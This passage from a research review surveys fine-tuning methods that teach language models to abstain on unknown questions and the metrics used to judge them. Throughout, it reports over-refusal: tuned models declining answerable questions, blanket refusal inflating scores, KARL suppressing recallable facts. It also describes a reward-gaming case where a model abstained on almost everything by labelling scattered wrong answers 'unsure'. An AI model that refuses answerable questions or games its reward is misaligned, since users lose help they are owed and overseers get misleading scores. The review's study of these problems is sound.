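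Real gradients have millions of entries, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose three unknown questions have gradients A = (4, 0), B = (2, 2) and C = (0, 1), so their average is U = (2, 1). Suppose also that K = (2, 0). A step along the first axis then teaches the model to abstain on both known and unknown questions, while a step along the second affects only unknown ones.

| Question | Refusal influence | Stable influence | Weight if GRAIT keeps two (τ = 2) |
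|---|---|---|---|
| A = (4, 0) | 8 | 0 | 0.54 |
| B = (2, 2) | 6 | 2 | 1.46 |
| C = (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | dropped |

A has the strongest effect on unknown questions but exactly the same effect on known ones, so GRAIT keeps it with a low weight. B gets the higher weight. C would teach abstention only on unknown questions, but its effect is small, so GRAIT eliminates it on the first score before applying the second, which would favor it.

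The derivation assumes that training and test questions come from the same distribution, so it gives no reason to expect the chosen questions to work equally well for other subjects. It also assumes that the average gradients for answering and abstaining are orthogonal, with an inner product of zero. For Llama 2 on MMLU, the inner product was 0.008, compared with 0.103 for the answering gradient with itself. But if the two were exactly orthogonal, a small step toward "I don't know" would leave the average loss on correct answers unchanged, and there would be no over-refusal to explain. The derivation accounts for over-refusal by also assuming that the right answer to a known question loses whatever "I don't know" gains. These two assumptions are hard to reconcile, so the argument for the weighting must rest on the experiments.

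### In-domain results

Both teams tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct. They trained on 5,000 MMLU questions or 10,000 TriviaQA questions and tested on other questions from the same dataset. The relabeling methods all used one known question for every four unknown ones. Llama 3 could already answer two thirds of the MMLU test questions, so this ratio greatly overstates the share it can't answer and probably encourages abstention by itself.

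In the table, "correctness only" means replacement without filtering for conflicts. The *GRAIT* paper calls it R-Tuning. The last column is the Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS), accuracy minus a weighted error rate. The weight is the untuned model's ratio of right to wrong answers, so abstaining at random scores zero.

| MMLU | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, untuned | 45.6% | 52.8% | 1.6% | 0 |
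| Llama 2, correctness only | 44.5% | 39.6% | 15.9% | 11.3 |
| Llama 2, CRaFT | 43.9% | 36.4% | 19.7% | 12.5 |
| Llama 2, GRAIT | 43.5% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 20.1 |
| Llama 3, untuned | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Llama 3, correctness only | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 20.4 |
| Llama 3, CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% | 34.0 |
| Llama 3, GRAIT | 50.4% | 6.9% | 42.7% | 36.4 |

On MMLU, CRaFT and GRAIT both gave fewer correct answers than the simpler method based on correctness only, although their papers present them as remedies for over-refusal. Their advantage is that they made fewer errors. With Llama 3, CRaFT's accuracy was 10.6 points lower than the simpler method's, and its error rate was 12.0 points lower. This is a large improvement in THS, which weights each of Llama 3's errors about twice as heavily as a correct answer. The additional abstentions were far from random, since more than half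 replaced errors, while only a quarter of the simpler model's answers were wrong. With Llama 2, GRAIT did clearly better than either alternative. Its error rate was 12.5 points lower than the simpler method's, and its accuracy was just one point lower.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues updated all the weights when training on TriviaQA, while Zhu, Jiang and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

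| TriviaQA, correct / wrong | Llama 2, all weights | Llama 2, LoRA | Llama 3, all weights | Llama 3, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 54.0% / 46.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 66.8% / 33.2% | 66.8% / 33.2% |
| Correctness only | 41.3% / 18.3% | 52.2% / 35.9% | 45.4% / 13.2% | 56.6% / 28.3% |
| CRaFT | 38.5% / 12.9% | 47.8% / 28.1% | 43.5% / 10.9% | 57.8% / 27.7% |
| GRAIT | not tested | 43.6% / 18.4% | not tested | 55.3% / 18.3% |

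The training method mattered at least as much as the choice of training questions. With correctness only, Llama 2 lost about 13 points of accuracy when all its weights were trained and less than 2 with LoRA, though with LoRA it also made almost twice as many errors. For Llama 3 with LoRA, correctness only had a THS of −0.5, so its abstention was no better than random even on familiar subjects. GRAIT scored 18.5 in the same setting, but the original version of CRaFT, which trained all the weights, scored 21.5. GRAIT's lead over CRaFT on TriviaQA therefore holds only for LoRA.

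Earlier training can matter too. Son and colleagues found that models taught safety refusal before abstention lost accuracy on knowledge questions and much of their general ability, while teaching abstention first preserved both.

### Which parts of the methods matter?

Zhu, Ma and colleagues also tested CRaFT's two filters separately. For Llama 3 on MMLU, using correctness alone gave a THS of 20.4. Selecting by certainty raised this to 27.2, removing the improving questions raised it to 25.0, and doing both raised it to 34.0. The other results were less consistent. For Llama 2 on MMLU, certainty alone scored 13.0, slightly above the full method's 12.5. For Llama 3 on TriviaQA, certainty alone scored 12.8, well below the 18.8 for correctness alone. Llama 3's score on MMLU also varied from 27.7 to 34.0 with rehearsal sets of between 200 and 1,629 questions, and the main results use the size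 that scored highest.

In GRAIT, the weighting meant to limit over-refusal has only a small effect. It raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.7 points in the four in-domain comparisons, and it raised THS from 35.5 to 36.4 for Llama 3 on MMLU. When the researchers replaced selection by refusal influence with R-Tuning's selection method, THS fell to 20.9.

That fall may have less to do with gradients than it seems. GRAIT chooses its known questions without using gradients at all, by taking those with the highest correctness. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues tried two alternatives with Llama 3 on MMLU:

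| Known questions in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest correctness | 50.4% | 6.9% | 42.7% | 36.4 |
| Random | 61.4% | 20.5% | 18.1% | 20.0 |
| Lowest correctness | 64.0% | 25.3% | 10.7% | 12.9 |

When GRAIT used randomly chosen known questions, it did no better than the correctness-only method, which scored 20.4. If the version without refusal influence also chose its known questions at random, that random choice could account for most of its poor result.

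In the same experiment, the model trained with borderline known questions abstained on only 10.7% of the test questions, compared with 42.7% for the model trained with the clearest ones. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues suggest that borderline known questions resemble the unknown ones, so the opposite labels weaken what the model learns about abstaining. That is plausible, but conflict seems to have caused too little abstention here, and under the theory of static conflict it should cause too much. The TriviaQA results fit the theory better. When Zhu, Ma and colleagues selected training data by certainty alone, abstention fell from 40.4% to 34.3% for Llama 2 and from 41.4% to 32.9% for Llama 3, and both models gave more correct answers.

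### Can better training data eliminate over-refusal?

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues concluded that their method can reduce over-refusal but can't remove it. For each unknown MMLU question, they measured its influence toward abstaining on other unknown questions and its influence toward abstaining on known ones. The correlation between the two was 0.886, so the questions that best teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer mostly also teach it to refuse questions it could answer.

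The correlation is a serious obstacle for any method that picks questions once and then trains on fixed labels. GRAIT does this, and lists its static treatment of training as a limitation. The correlation is less of an obstacle for methods that update the labels as the model learns. KARL, by Gao and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalizes the model's own responses. The model responds to each question several times during training. If any response is correct, the correct ones receive +1, while errors and abstentions receive -1. If none is correct, abstentions receive +1 and errors receive -1. A question can therefore move from unknown to known as soon as the model starts to get it right.

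On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 42.7% correctly and 16.7% wrongly after this training, compared with 24.8% and 18.4% after relabeling. But when Gao and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the model never abstained and answered 56.3% correctly. Some of the extra correct answers were surely lucky guesses, but others were probably facts that the model could have learned to recall and that KARL trained it to withhold.

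## What other ways are there to decide what a model does not know, and what it should say?

R-Tuning labels a question unknown after a single wrong answer, and CRaFT and GRAIT mainly change which labeled questions the model trains on. Other researchers have changed the test for what counts as unknown, or the response the model learns to give.

### Counting correct answers

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, asked Llama 2 13B Chat each training question ten times at a temperature of 1. They call the fraction of correct responses the expected accuracy. The simplest version of their method, Absolute, counts a question as known if its expected accuracy is at least 0.1, meaning at least one of the ten responses is correct. The model then trains on one of its own correct responses to each known question and on a fixed apology for being unable to answer each unknown one.

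R-Tuning's rule, based on a single attempt, is stricter than this one but more lenient than Cheng and colleagues', which required ten correct responses out of ten. Yang and colleagues chose training questions so that the model's most probable answer was wrong on half of them. They estimated that only about a quarter were questions the model could hardly be expected to answer. R-Tuning's rule would therefore have produced about twice as many "I don't know" labels from the same data.

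Labels made for one model work less well for another. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on its own labels, it either answered correctly or rightly abstained on 74.75% of the TriviaQA test questions. The figure was 69.00% with labels made for Mistral 7B and 61.92% with labels made for Baichuan2 7B. Some of this drop probably came from the higher number of "I don't know" labels for both of the other models. Still, a developer has to repeat the sampling for each new model, a drawback that Gao and colleagues attribute to supervised methods in general.

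### One question under different rules

Suppose we ask a model ten times which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of, and it says "Bulgaria" four times, "Romania" five times and "Serbia" once. The correct answer is Bulgaria.

| Labeling rule | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues: known if all ten responses are correct | "I don't know" |
| Yang and colleagues, Absolute: known if at least one is correct | "Bulgaria" |
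| Yang and colleagues, Confidence: same cutoff, with confidence stated | "Bulgaria", after a statement of about 40% confidence |
| Yang and colleagues, Multisample: a separate label for each response | "Bulgaria" in four examples, "I don't know" in six |

R-Tuning would classify the question by the model's single most probable answer, which is probably "Romania" here, so the question would go into the unknown set.

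Yang and colleagues compared their rules by training on 8,000 TriviaQA questions and testing on others from the same source. In the table below, the second column covers questions that neither the original model nor the tuned one answered correctly. The third covers questions the original model got right. Accuracy includes the occasional response that expresses doubt but still contains the right answer.

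| Training target | Abstained, neither model correct | Abstained, original model correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0% | 0% | 73.71% |
| Absolute | 47.70% | 9.94% | 71.30% |
| Confidence as a number | 61.11% | 12.38% | 69.80% |
| Confidence in words | 58.91% | 10.68% | 73.34% |
| Multisample | 67.72% | 15.89% | 68.88% |

Having the model state its confidence in words seems to help. The Absolute and Confidence rules assign "I don't know" to exactly the same questions, but under the Confidence rule the model abstained on 11 percentage points more of the questions it would have got wrong, and over-refusal barely rose.

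Multisample's lead is harder to interpret. A model that learned its proportions perfectly would give "I don't know" a 60% probability on the Parvanov question. Yang and colleagues tested at a temperature of zero, which selects the most probable response, so that model would abstain. Multisample therefore works like a cutoff near one half, much stricter than Absolute's one in ten. Raising Absolute's cutoff also made the model abstain more on both kinds of question. The model also saw five times as many examples under Multisample, which turns each question into ten examples but makes one pass over the data instead of two.

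### Degrees of knowledge

A cutoff groups a fact that the model recalls half the time with facts it either never or always recalls. Gekhman and colleagues used four grades instead. They gave PaLM 2-S ten prompts for each question, and each prompt contained four example questions about the same type of fact. For each prompt, they took the model's most probable answer and sampled 16 others at a temperature of 0.5.

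- HighlyKnown: the most probable answer is correct with all ten prompts (24% of the questions).
- MaybeKnown: it is correct with some of the prompts (23%).
- WeaklyKnown: it is never correct, but at least one sampled answer is (17%).
- Unknown: all 170 answers are wrong (36%).

This took more than 15 million responses for the whole dataset, but it made the Unknown label quite reliable. The tuned models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, whatever mixture they were trained on. With fewer prompts, more questions that the model could answer were labeled Unknown.

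The middle grades mattered for training. A model tuned only on HighlyKnown facts answered 40.5% of all test questions correctly, and one tuned only on MaybeKnown facts answered 43.6%. Most of the difference came from MaybeKnown test questions, where the first model scored 60.1% and the second 69.9%. A rule as strict as Cheng and colleagues' would label many MaybeKnown facts "I don't know", and so discard some of the most useful examples of answering.

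Gekhman and colleagues also tested whether relabeling prevents the harm that unknown facts do in long training. Half of their training questions were Unknown. They trained one model on the true answers to these questions and another on "I don't know" instead. The table compares early stopping, after roughly five to ten passes over the data, with 50 passes. The last column is the product of the other two.

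| Labels for Unknown questions | Training | Answer rate | Accuracy on answered questions | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | Early stopping | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| True answers | 50 passes | 100% | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 55.6% | 61.8% | 34.4% |

Accuracy on the answered questions stayed at 61.8% with relabeling but fell by more than four points with ordinary labels. This is good evidence that relabeling protects against overfitting, though it comes from one model. The protection was partial, because the relabeled model also abstained more after long training. Its share of correct answers among all questions fell by about two points, roughly half the loss with ordinary labels. At both stages, it gave fewer correct answers in total than the model that always answered.

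### Labels without reference answers

Counting how many of a model's answers are correct requires someone to supply the correct answers. *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoKE, a method that uses the model's token probabilities instead. The model gives its most probable answer to each question, and CoKE takes the lowest probability among that answer's tokens as the confidence. An answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.90 has a confidence of 0.30. Chen and colleagues ranked the TriviaQA training questions by confidence, labeled the bottom 10% unknown and the top 20% known, and dropped the rest, which left about 23,000 questions.

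They then trained the model on three versions of each question: whether it knows the answer, what the answer is, and whether it is sure of a given answer. An extra term in the loss penalizes squared differences between the probabilities of equivalent responses to the three versions. They updated only the attention layers, because earlier research had located stored facts mainly in other layers.

Chen and colleagues scored models by averaging the rate of correct answers on questions the original model got right and the rate of abstentions or correct answers on the rest. On TriviaQA, Llama 2 7B Chat scored 75.0 with CoKE and 79.4 after relabeling with reference answers. Applying a cutoff to the lowest token probability, without training, scored 74.0, though choosing the cutoff required labeled data. So on familiar questions, CoKE did little more than teach the model to express in words a signal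 it already had. CoKE also puts confident mistakes in the known set and trains the model to give those wrong answers.

Agreement among sampled answers is another signal that needs no reference answers. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024) refines R-Tuning-U's measure by grouping answers by meaning before calculating the entropy. On the paper's own metric, which combines accuracy with willingness to answer, labels from semantic entropy matched or beat labels from reference answers. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, found that semantic entropy did worse on ParaRel than R-Tuning, which uses reference answers. They scored models by the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for answering known questions and one for abstaining on unknown ones. Llama 3 8B scored 76.6 with semantic entropy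 and 79.0 with R-Tuning, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 76.5 and 82.7.

An and Xu's own method, FiSCoRe, labels each answer separately. The model answers a question ten times, saying "sure" or "unsure" each time, and a second model groups two answers together if each implies the other. The correct label for an answer is "sure" if its group has at least five members and "unsure" otherwise. In the Parvanov example, "Romania" has a group of five and "Bulgaria" a group of four, so FiSCoRe labels the wrong answer "sure" and the right one "unsure".

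An and Xu used these labels as rewards in reinforcement learning and added a second reward for correct answers. Without the second reward, the model learned to abstain on almost everything, because it could earn the first by giving scattered wrong answers and calling them "unsure". With both rewards, Llama 3 8B scored 74.3 on ParaRel, below R-Tuning, but its accuracy was higher, at 59.4% compared with 40.5%.

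### Supervised methods from 2026

Supervised work in 2026 has continued to vary the source of the labels. The probe-based selection in *Purging the Gray Zone* belongs with CoKE because both rely on a signal inside the model.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) begins with supervised training on questions from existing datasets, including questions with false premises, questions with missing information and unsolvable math problems. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, writes the target responses, which are meant to teach the tuned model to abstain and then explain what is wrong or missing. This gives the user more information than a stock phrase does. But the datasets determine which questions are labeled unanswerable, so a model with different gaps in its knowledge would get the same labels.

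For questions that come with documents, *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) labels examples by how much of the chain of evidence is present. Suppose a question asks where a film's director was born, and one passage names the director while another gives her birthplace. The model should abstain when it has only the first passage and answer when it has both. The training score compares the model's tendency to answer with its tendency to abstain at adjacent levels of evidence. Because one question can supply examples of both behaviors, it is harder for the model to learn to abstain based on topic alone.

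Bad labels are still a problem. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of fine-tuning aligned with a model's knowledge, gives examples of over-refusal in both the training data and the tuned models' responses.

### Adjustable caution

To change how cautious a model trained on a fixed phrase is, a developer must move the cutoff, relabel the data and train again. Cheng and colleagues avoided this by training one model on the combined datasets for all ten possible cutoffs, with the level of caution stated as a number at the start of each prompt. Changing the number changes how readily the model abstains. The combined model responded appropriately to 75.91% of the TriviaQA test questions, slightly more than the 74.75% for the model with one fixed cutoff.

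A model can also state its confidence and let whoever uses it choose the cutoff. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) trains a model to state its confidence before it answers. The training target is the model's expected accuracy over several sampled answers, which would be 0.4 for the Parvanov question.

Other methods add a special token to the vocabulary and use its probability as a measure of doubt. In *I Don't Know* (2024), the model learns such a token from ordinary pretraining text, without any labeled questions. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, brought the idea to fine-tuning with a method called SEAL. Whenever the correct next token is not the model's top choice, SEAL moves part of the training target to a "reject" token:

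α = τ (1 − p(correct token) / p(most probable token))

Here α is the share moved and τ its upper limit, normally 0.5. If the model gives "Bulgaria" a probability of 0.2 and "Romania" 0.5, α is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3. The loss is then

L = −0.7 log p("Bulgaria") − 0.3 log p(reject)

When the model's top choice is correct, α is zero and an extra term penalizes any probability on the reject token. SEAL recalculates α throughout training, so the label changes as the model learns. However, at least half of the target always stays on the correct token, so the model still trains on facts it doesn't know. A low probability may also reflect unexpected wording rather than a missing fact.

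Huang and colleagues trained on questions generated from Wikipedia and tested only on other datasets, so they have no strictly in-domain result. On 500 questions from PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, the reject token had a probability below 0.1 for 75.2% of the known questions and was among the three most probable next tokens for 77.8% of the unknown ones. They mainly use the token to steer the model toward safer answers, but it can also trigger abstention. If the model generates it, the system discards the unfinished answer and has the model write a refusal. In this mode, SEAL beat R-Tuning at answering known questions and at declining unknown ones.

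In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) begin every training response with either a "refuse" token or a "respond" token. After training, the model refuses whenever the probability of "refuse" exceeds a threshold, which the developer can change at any time. The labels come from CoCoNot, a dataset that sorts requests into five categories, one of which is safety, so the scores mix abstention with safety refusals. On CoCoNot's test set, adding the tokens raised the F1 score for refusing from 0.918 to 0.940 without any adjustment to the threshold.

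Lowering the threshold T to 0.1 made the model refuse more of the requests it should refuse, but refusals of acceptable requests also rose, from 13.3% to 22.8%. Using a separate token for each category gave finer control, because each category could have its own threshold. When T was set to 0.1 for only the two categories that the model most often failed to refuse, F1 rose from 0.935 to 0.946, and refusals of acceptable requests rose from 11.6% to 11.9%. Jain and colleagues chose those thresholds on the test questions, so the gain on new questions would probably be smaller.

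## How can one tell real discrimination from a model that simply refuses more?

With a refusal token, a developer can make a model decline more often just by lowering a threshold, and the model learns nothing about which questions it can answer. Fine-tuning can have the same result. A rise in abstention is a blanket refusal if it is equally large for answerable and unanswerable questions. In this invented example, two tuned models start from the same untuned one:

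| | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Abstains on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 10% | 5% |
| Tuned model A | 90% | 85% |
| Tuned model B | 70% | 10% |

B has mostly learned to decline the right questions, while A abstains 80 points more on answerable and unanswerable questions alike. A therefore looks better if only the unanswerable questions are scored.

When Zhang and colleagues tested the original R-Tuning models on three sets of unanswerable questions, they didn't include answerable ones for comparison. One set came from SelfAware, which also has 2,337 answerable questions. LLaMA-7B, trained with replacement, declined more than 97% of each unanswerable set. But after replacement training on MMLU, the same base model also declined 90% of the in-domain MMLU questions, all of which have answers, so the high refusal rates on unanswerable questions are weak evidence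 of good judgment.

Itai and colleagues report an abstention rate along with an "over-abstention rate" on answerable questions. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests models on questions about supplied documents, reports a false refusal rate and a missed refusal rate.

### Answerable twins

The answerable questions also have to resemble the unanswerable ones. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models questions that the accompanying image could not settle. As a control, they asked the models to explain what was in each of 176 images, and no model declined. This control can detect a model that refuses everything, but not one that refuses every specific question about an image.

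A closer control changes only the feature that makes the question unanswerable. For *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), Wilcox, Gao and colleagues wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research papers, each with the option "I abstain from answering". One version of each question included the correct answer, and the other replaced it with a fourth wrong answer. They gave both versions to eight current models, three times each.

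When the correct answer was among the options, the models' abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63.0%. Removing it raised abstention by only 5.05 points on average, and the rise was statistically significant for just two models. One of them, OpenAI's ChatGPT Astra, abstained on 63.0% of the questions with the correct answer and about 74% without it. The 74% figure alone would make Astra look good at noticing when no option is right. Astra had the highest F1 score for abstention, so a combined score can also hide a strong general tendency to abstain.

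The small shift may also reflect missing knowledge. A model that doesn't know the Arctic finding can't tell that the correct option has been removed, and it may be right to abstain on both versions. The twins show whether a model responds to the missing answer, but not whether a failure to respond comes from poor judgment or missing knowledge.

### Why accuracy on answered questions can mislead

Suppose an untuned model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 wrongly. After tuning, it answers four questions, all correctly, and abstains on the rest. Its accuracy on answered questions has risen from 60% to 100%, but it is now of little use because it abstains on at least 56 questions it previously answered correctly.

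Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out that any single score over all questions must give abstention some value. Overall accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, while the error rate counts it as a correct one, so withholding answers at random lowers the error rate. Accuracy minus the error rate values an abstention halfway between a correct answer and a wrong one.

Comparing a tuned model with its untuned version question by question can also mislead. Yang and colleagues' honesty score averages two shares: the share of abstentions on questions that neither version answered correctly, and the share of questions the untuned version got right on which the tuned one did not abstain. Zhu, Ma and colleagues constructed a counterexample with two models tuned from one that got 50 of 100 questions right. The first gives 30 correct and 20 wrong answers. The second gives 30 correct and 15 wrong,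 which is clearly better, but its honesty score is 79.4, compared with 80 for the first. The second model abstained on five more of the questions that the untuned model got right, which lowered its score by more than the five questions it newly answered correctly raised it.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues also say that accuracy on answered questions ranks this pair wrongly. That seems to be a miscalculation, since the two accuracies are 60% (30 out of 50) and 67% (30 out of 45).

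### The Truthful Helpfulness Score

To replace these measures, Zhu, Ma and colleagues proposed THS, the weighted difference between accuracy and error rate in the tables for CRaFT and GRAIT. They plot each model as a point, with its share of correct answers on the horizontal axis and its share of wrong answers on the vertical one. Let the untuned model be at (c₀, w₀) and the tuned model at (c, w). The score compares two areas. One is the area of the parallelogram formed by the lines from the origin to these two points, which is c·w₀ − w·c₀. It is negative if the tuned model has the worse ratio of right to wrong answers. The other is the same area for a perfect model at (1, 0), which is w₀. Dividing the first by the second gives

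THS = (c·w₀ − w·c₀) / w₀ = c − w · (c₀/w₀)

Now suppose the tuned model is just the untuned one with some answers withheld at random, so that a share k remains. On average, it gives k·c₀ correct answers and k·w₀ wrong ones. Its score is

THS = k·c₀ − k·w₀ · (c₀/w₀) = k·c₀ − k·c₀ = 0

The result is zero for any k, so a model can't raise its expected score by abstaining more often at random. If it withheld every wrong answer and no correct one, it would score c₀, and it could score higher only by giving new correct answers.

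For Llama 3 8B on MMLU, the untuned model was right on 66.8% of the questions and wrong on 33.1%. After CRaFT, it was right on 53.3% and wrong on 9.6%:

THS = 53.3 − 9.6 × (66.8/33.1) = 53.3 − 19.4 = 33.9

The published score is 34.0, and the difference is rounding. A model that abstained perfectly but gained no new knowledge would have scored 66.8, about twice CRaFT's score. Zhu, Ma and colleagues also tried telling the untuned model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know. That scored 15.6, a more demanding baseline than zero.

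### What THS leaves out

The penalty for an error depends on how good the untuned model was. For Llama 3, it was about 2.0 on MMLU but 0.68 on Natural Questions, where the untuned model got 40.3% right and 59.7% wrong. A tuned model with 40% correct and 20% wrong answers would score about 0 on MMLU and 26 on Natural Questions, so scores from different datasets or different starting models can't be compared directly.

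The penalty also implies a rule for when to answer. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering adds p − (1 − p)·c₀/w₀ to its expected score. When c₀ and w₀ add up to 1, this is positive only if p is greater than c₀. To maximize THS, Llama 3 should answer an MMLU question only if it is more than 67% likely to be right, and a Natural Questions question only if it is more than 40% likely to be right. The harm done by a wrong answer doesn't justify that difference. A developer who knows how harmful an error is should weight errors by that harm instead.

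A model can also raise its THS by learning new facts. Ordinary tuning on MMLU, with no "I don't know" labels, raised Llama 3's accuracy to 69.5% and gave it a THS of 8.0, although it answered every question. If half of its answers were then withheld at random, it would still score about 4. Ordinary tuning on TriviaQA, however, lowered Llama 3's accuracy and gave it a THS of about −22. A tuned model that abstained sensibly could therefore still score poorly if the tuning had made its answers less accurate.

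### Comparing at equal answer rates

CRaFT's model answered 62.9% of the MMLU questions, getting 53.3% of all questions right and 9.6% wrong. If the untuned model's answers were withheld at random until it answered the same number, it would get about 42% right and 21% wrong. THS is based on this comparison, but random withholding is a weak baseline. Zhang, Wang and colleagues use a stronger one, as in their re-run of R-Tuning, by withholding the untuned model's least confident answers until the answer rates match.

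They then split any difference into two parts, better answers and better choices about what to withhold. Suppose an untuned model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong. The tuned model abstains on 40 questions, 30 of which the untuned model had got wrong. It also corrects five of the old errors and makes two new ones. The number of errors left is

40 − (5 − 2) − 30 = 7

so 7 of its 60 answers, or 11.7%, are wrong. Its net gain from better answering is three questions. Its precision in withholding is 30 out of 40, or 75%, compared with 40% for random withholding.

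The researchers applied this split to TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, an average of 84.3% of the answers withheld by the TruthRL-trained models would have been wrong. The figure was almost the same, 84.6%, when the researchers used semantic entropy to choose which of the untuned models' answers to withhold. It was only 59.5% when they used token probability, so a comparison with that method alone would make the training look very effective. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers.

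One study trained models for accuracy alone and used a separate probe to decide which answers to withhold. At equal answer rates, this approach had an average error rate 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning and 1.5 points lower than TruthRL. So a tuned model can beat its untuned version without learning anything special about abstention.

### Ranking measures

An equal-rate comparison tests one answer rate at a time, while AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all of them. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. In the earlier example of four ranked answers, only the third is wrong. Two of the three correct answers rank above it, so the AUROC is 0.67, while the average precision is 0.92. A random ranking has an expected AUROC of 0.5 however accurate the model is, but its expected average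 precision depends on the model's accuracy.

AUROC needs graded confidence scores, but a model trained to abstain with a fixed phrase only answers or abstains. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, estimate a similar quantity from two test runs. In the first, the model may abstain. In the second, the prompt requires the model to answer every question it declined. The questions are then sorted into a two-by-two table by whether the model abstained and whether its answer was wrong. They assume that the tendencies to abstain and to err follow a bivariate normal distribution, fit that distribution to the table, and convert the result to a rank correlation called the Refusal Index.

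The Refusal Index measures how well a model chooses which questions to decline. In one test, five models were given short factual questions from SimpleQA under four prompts that encouraged different degrees of caution. On average, the standard deviation across prompts was 39% of the mean for the abstention rate and 19% for accuracy on answered questions, but only 9% for the Refusal Index. The prompts mostly changed how often the models abstained and had little effect on how well they chose when to do so.

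However, the index could fail on heavily tuned models. Pan, Xu and colleagues grade an abstention in the second run as a wrong answer. The models they tested rarely abstained when told to answer, but one trained to say "I don't know" might still abstain, which would make its unnecessary abstentions look justified. Ranking measures also don't capture the threshold at which a model abstains, so a model could have a perfect AUROC and still abstain on 95% of the questions.

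### Testing the untuned model on the chosen questions

Zhang and colleagues' check on R-Tuning, which scored the untuned model on the questions the tuned one chose to answer, avoids the problem of new knowledge. If the choice was informed by what the model already knew, the untuned model should do better on those questions than on the whole test. Its accuracy on the declined questions follows from the other figures:

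accuracy on declined = (accuracy on all − answer rate × accuracy on chosen) / (1 − answer rate)

These are the in-domain results for replacement:

| Test | Answer rate | Untuned accuracy, chosen questions | Untuned accuracy, declined questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, OpenLLaMA-3B | 44.7% | 71.5% | 7.8% |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-7B | 44.1% | 72.2% | 10.6% |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-13B | 44.0% | 78.5% | 12.5% |
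| MMLU, OpenLLaMA-3B | 5.8% | 18.4% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, LLaMA-7B | 9.6% | 41.2% | 25.2% |
| MMLU, LLaMA-13B | 42.5% | 55.5% | 31.0% |

The gap is very large on ParaRel and smaller on MMLU. For OpenLLaMA-3B on MMLU, the gap has the wrong sign, but with only about 140 chosen questions, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Even a large gap doesn't prove that the model's refusals depend on its own knowledge. If the untuned model was good at citizenship questions and bad at birthplaces, a tuned model could produce a large gap by answering the first kind and refusing the second. The check also doesn't credit the model for questions it learned to answer during tuning.

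### Replies that abstain and answer at once

All these measures depend on correctly sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained, but some replies fit more than one category. Wen and colleagues call replies such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." "partial abstention". Zhu, Ma and colleagues first searched each reply for refusal keywords and counted it as an abstention if it contained any. Pan, Xu and colleagues told their automated grader to count any reply containing "UNKNOWN" or "UNANSWERED" as an abstention, regardless of what else it contained.

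Such rules can hide errors. Suppose a model gives 50 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and 40 abstentions. With an error weight of 2, its THS is 30. If 10 of the abstentions also contain a wrong guess that a user might believe, the error count should arguably be 20 and the score 10.

Suresh and colleagues' automated judge gave each reply a main label (an attempted answer, or a refusal for lack of evidence, for safety or for no clear reason) and separately marked replies as mixed if they both refused and tried to answer. Without extra training, at most 5.3% of a model's replies were mixed, whether it received the original questions or the same questions with an instruction to refuse if the evidence was insufficient. After training to encourage refusal, the share reached 33.2% in the worst case. The refusal rate still rose when the researchers excluded mixed replies, so the training had a real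 effect, but the headline rates overstated how often the models refused without also trying to answer.

| Measure | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention on unanswerable questions | Too little abstention | Blanket refusal |
| Abstention on answerable twins as well | Blanket refusal | Whether a model abstains on both because it lacks the fact |
| Accuracy on answered questions | More reliable answers | Correct answers lost to abstention |
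| THS | Improvement over random withholding | Whether the gain comes from abstention or new knowledge |
| Error rate at equal answer rates | Improvement over a confidence threshold | Whether the answer rate is sensible |
| AUROC, Refusal Index | How closely doubt follows error | Over-refusal from a badly placed cutoff |
| Untuned accuracy on chosen questions | Selection of questions the model could already answer | Questions it learned to answer during tuning |
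| Separate label for mixed replies | Guesses hidden among abstentions | Whether abstaining was right |

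## Does abstention learned on one subject or dataset carry over to another?

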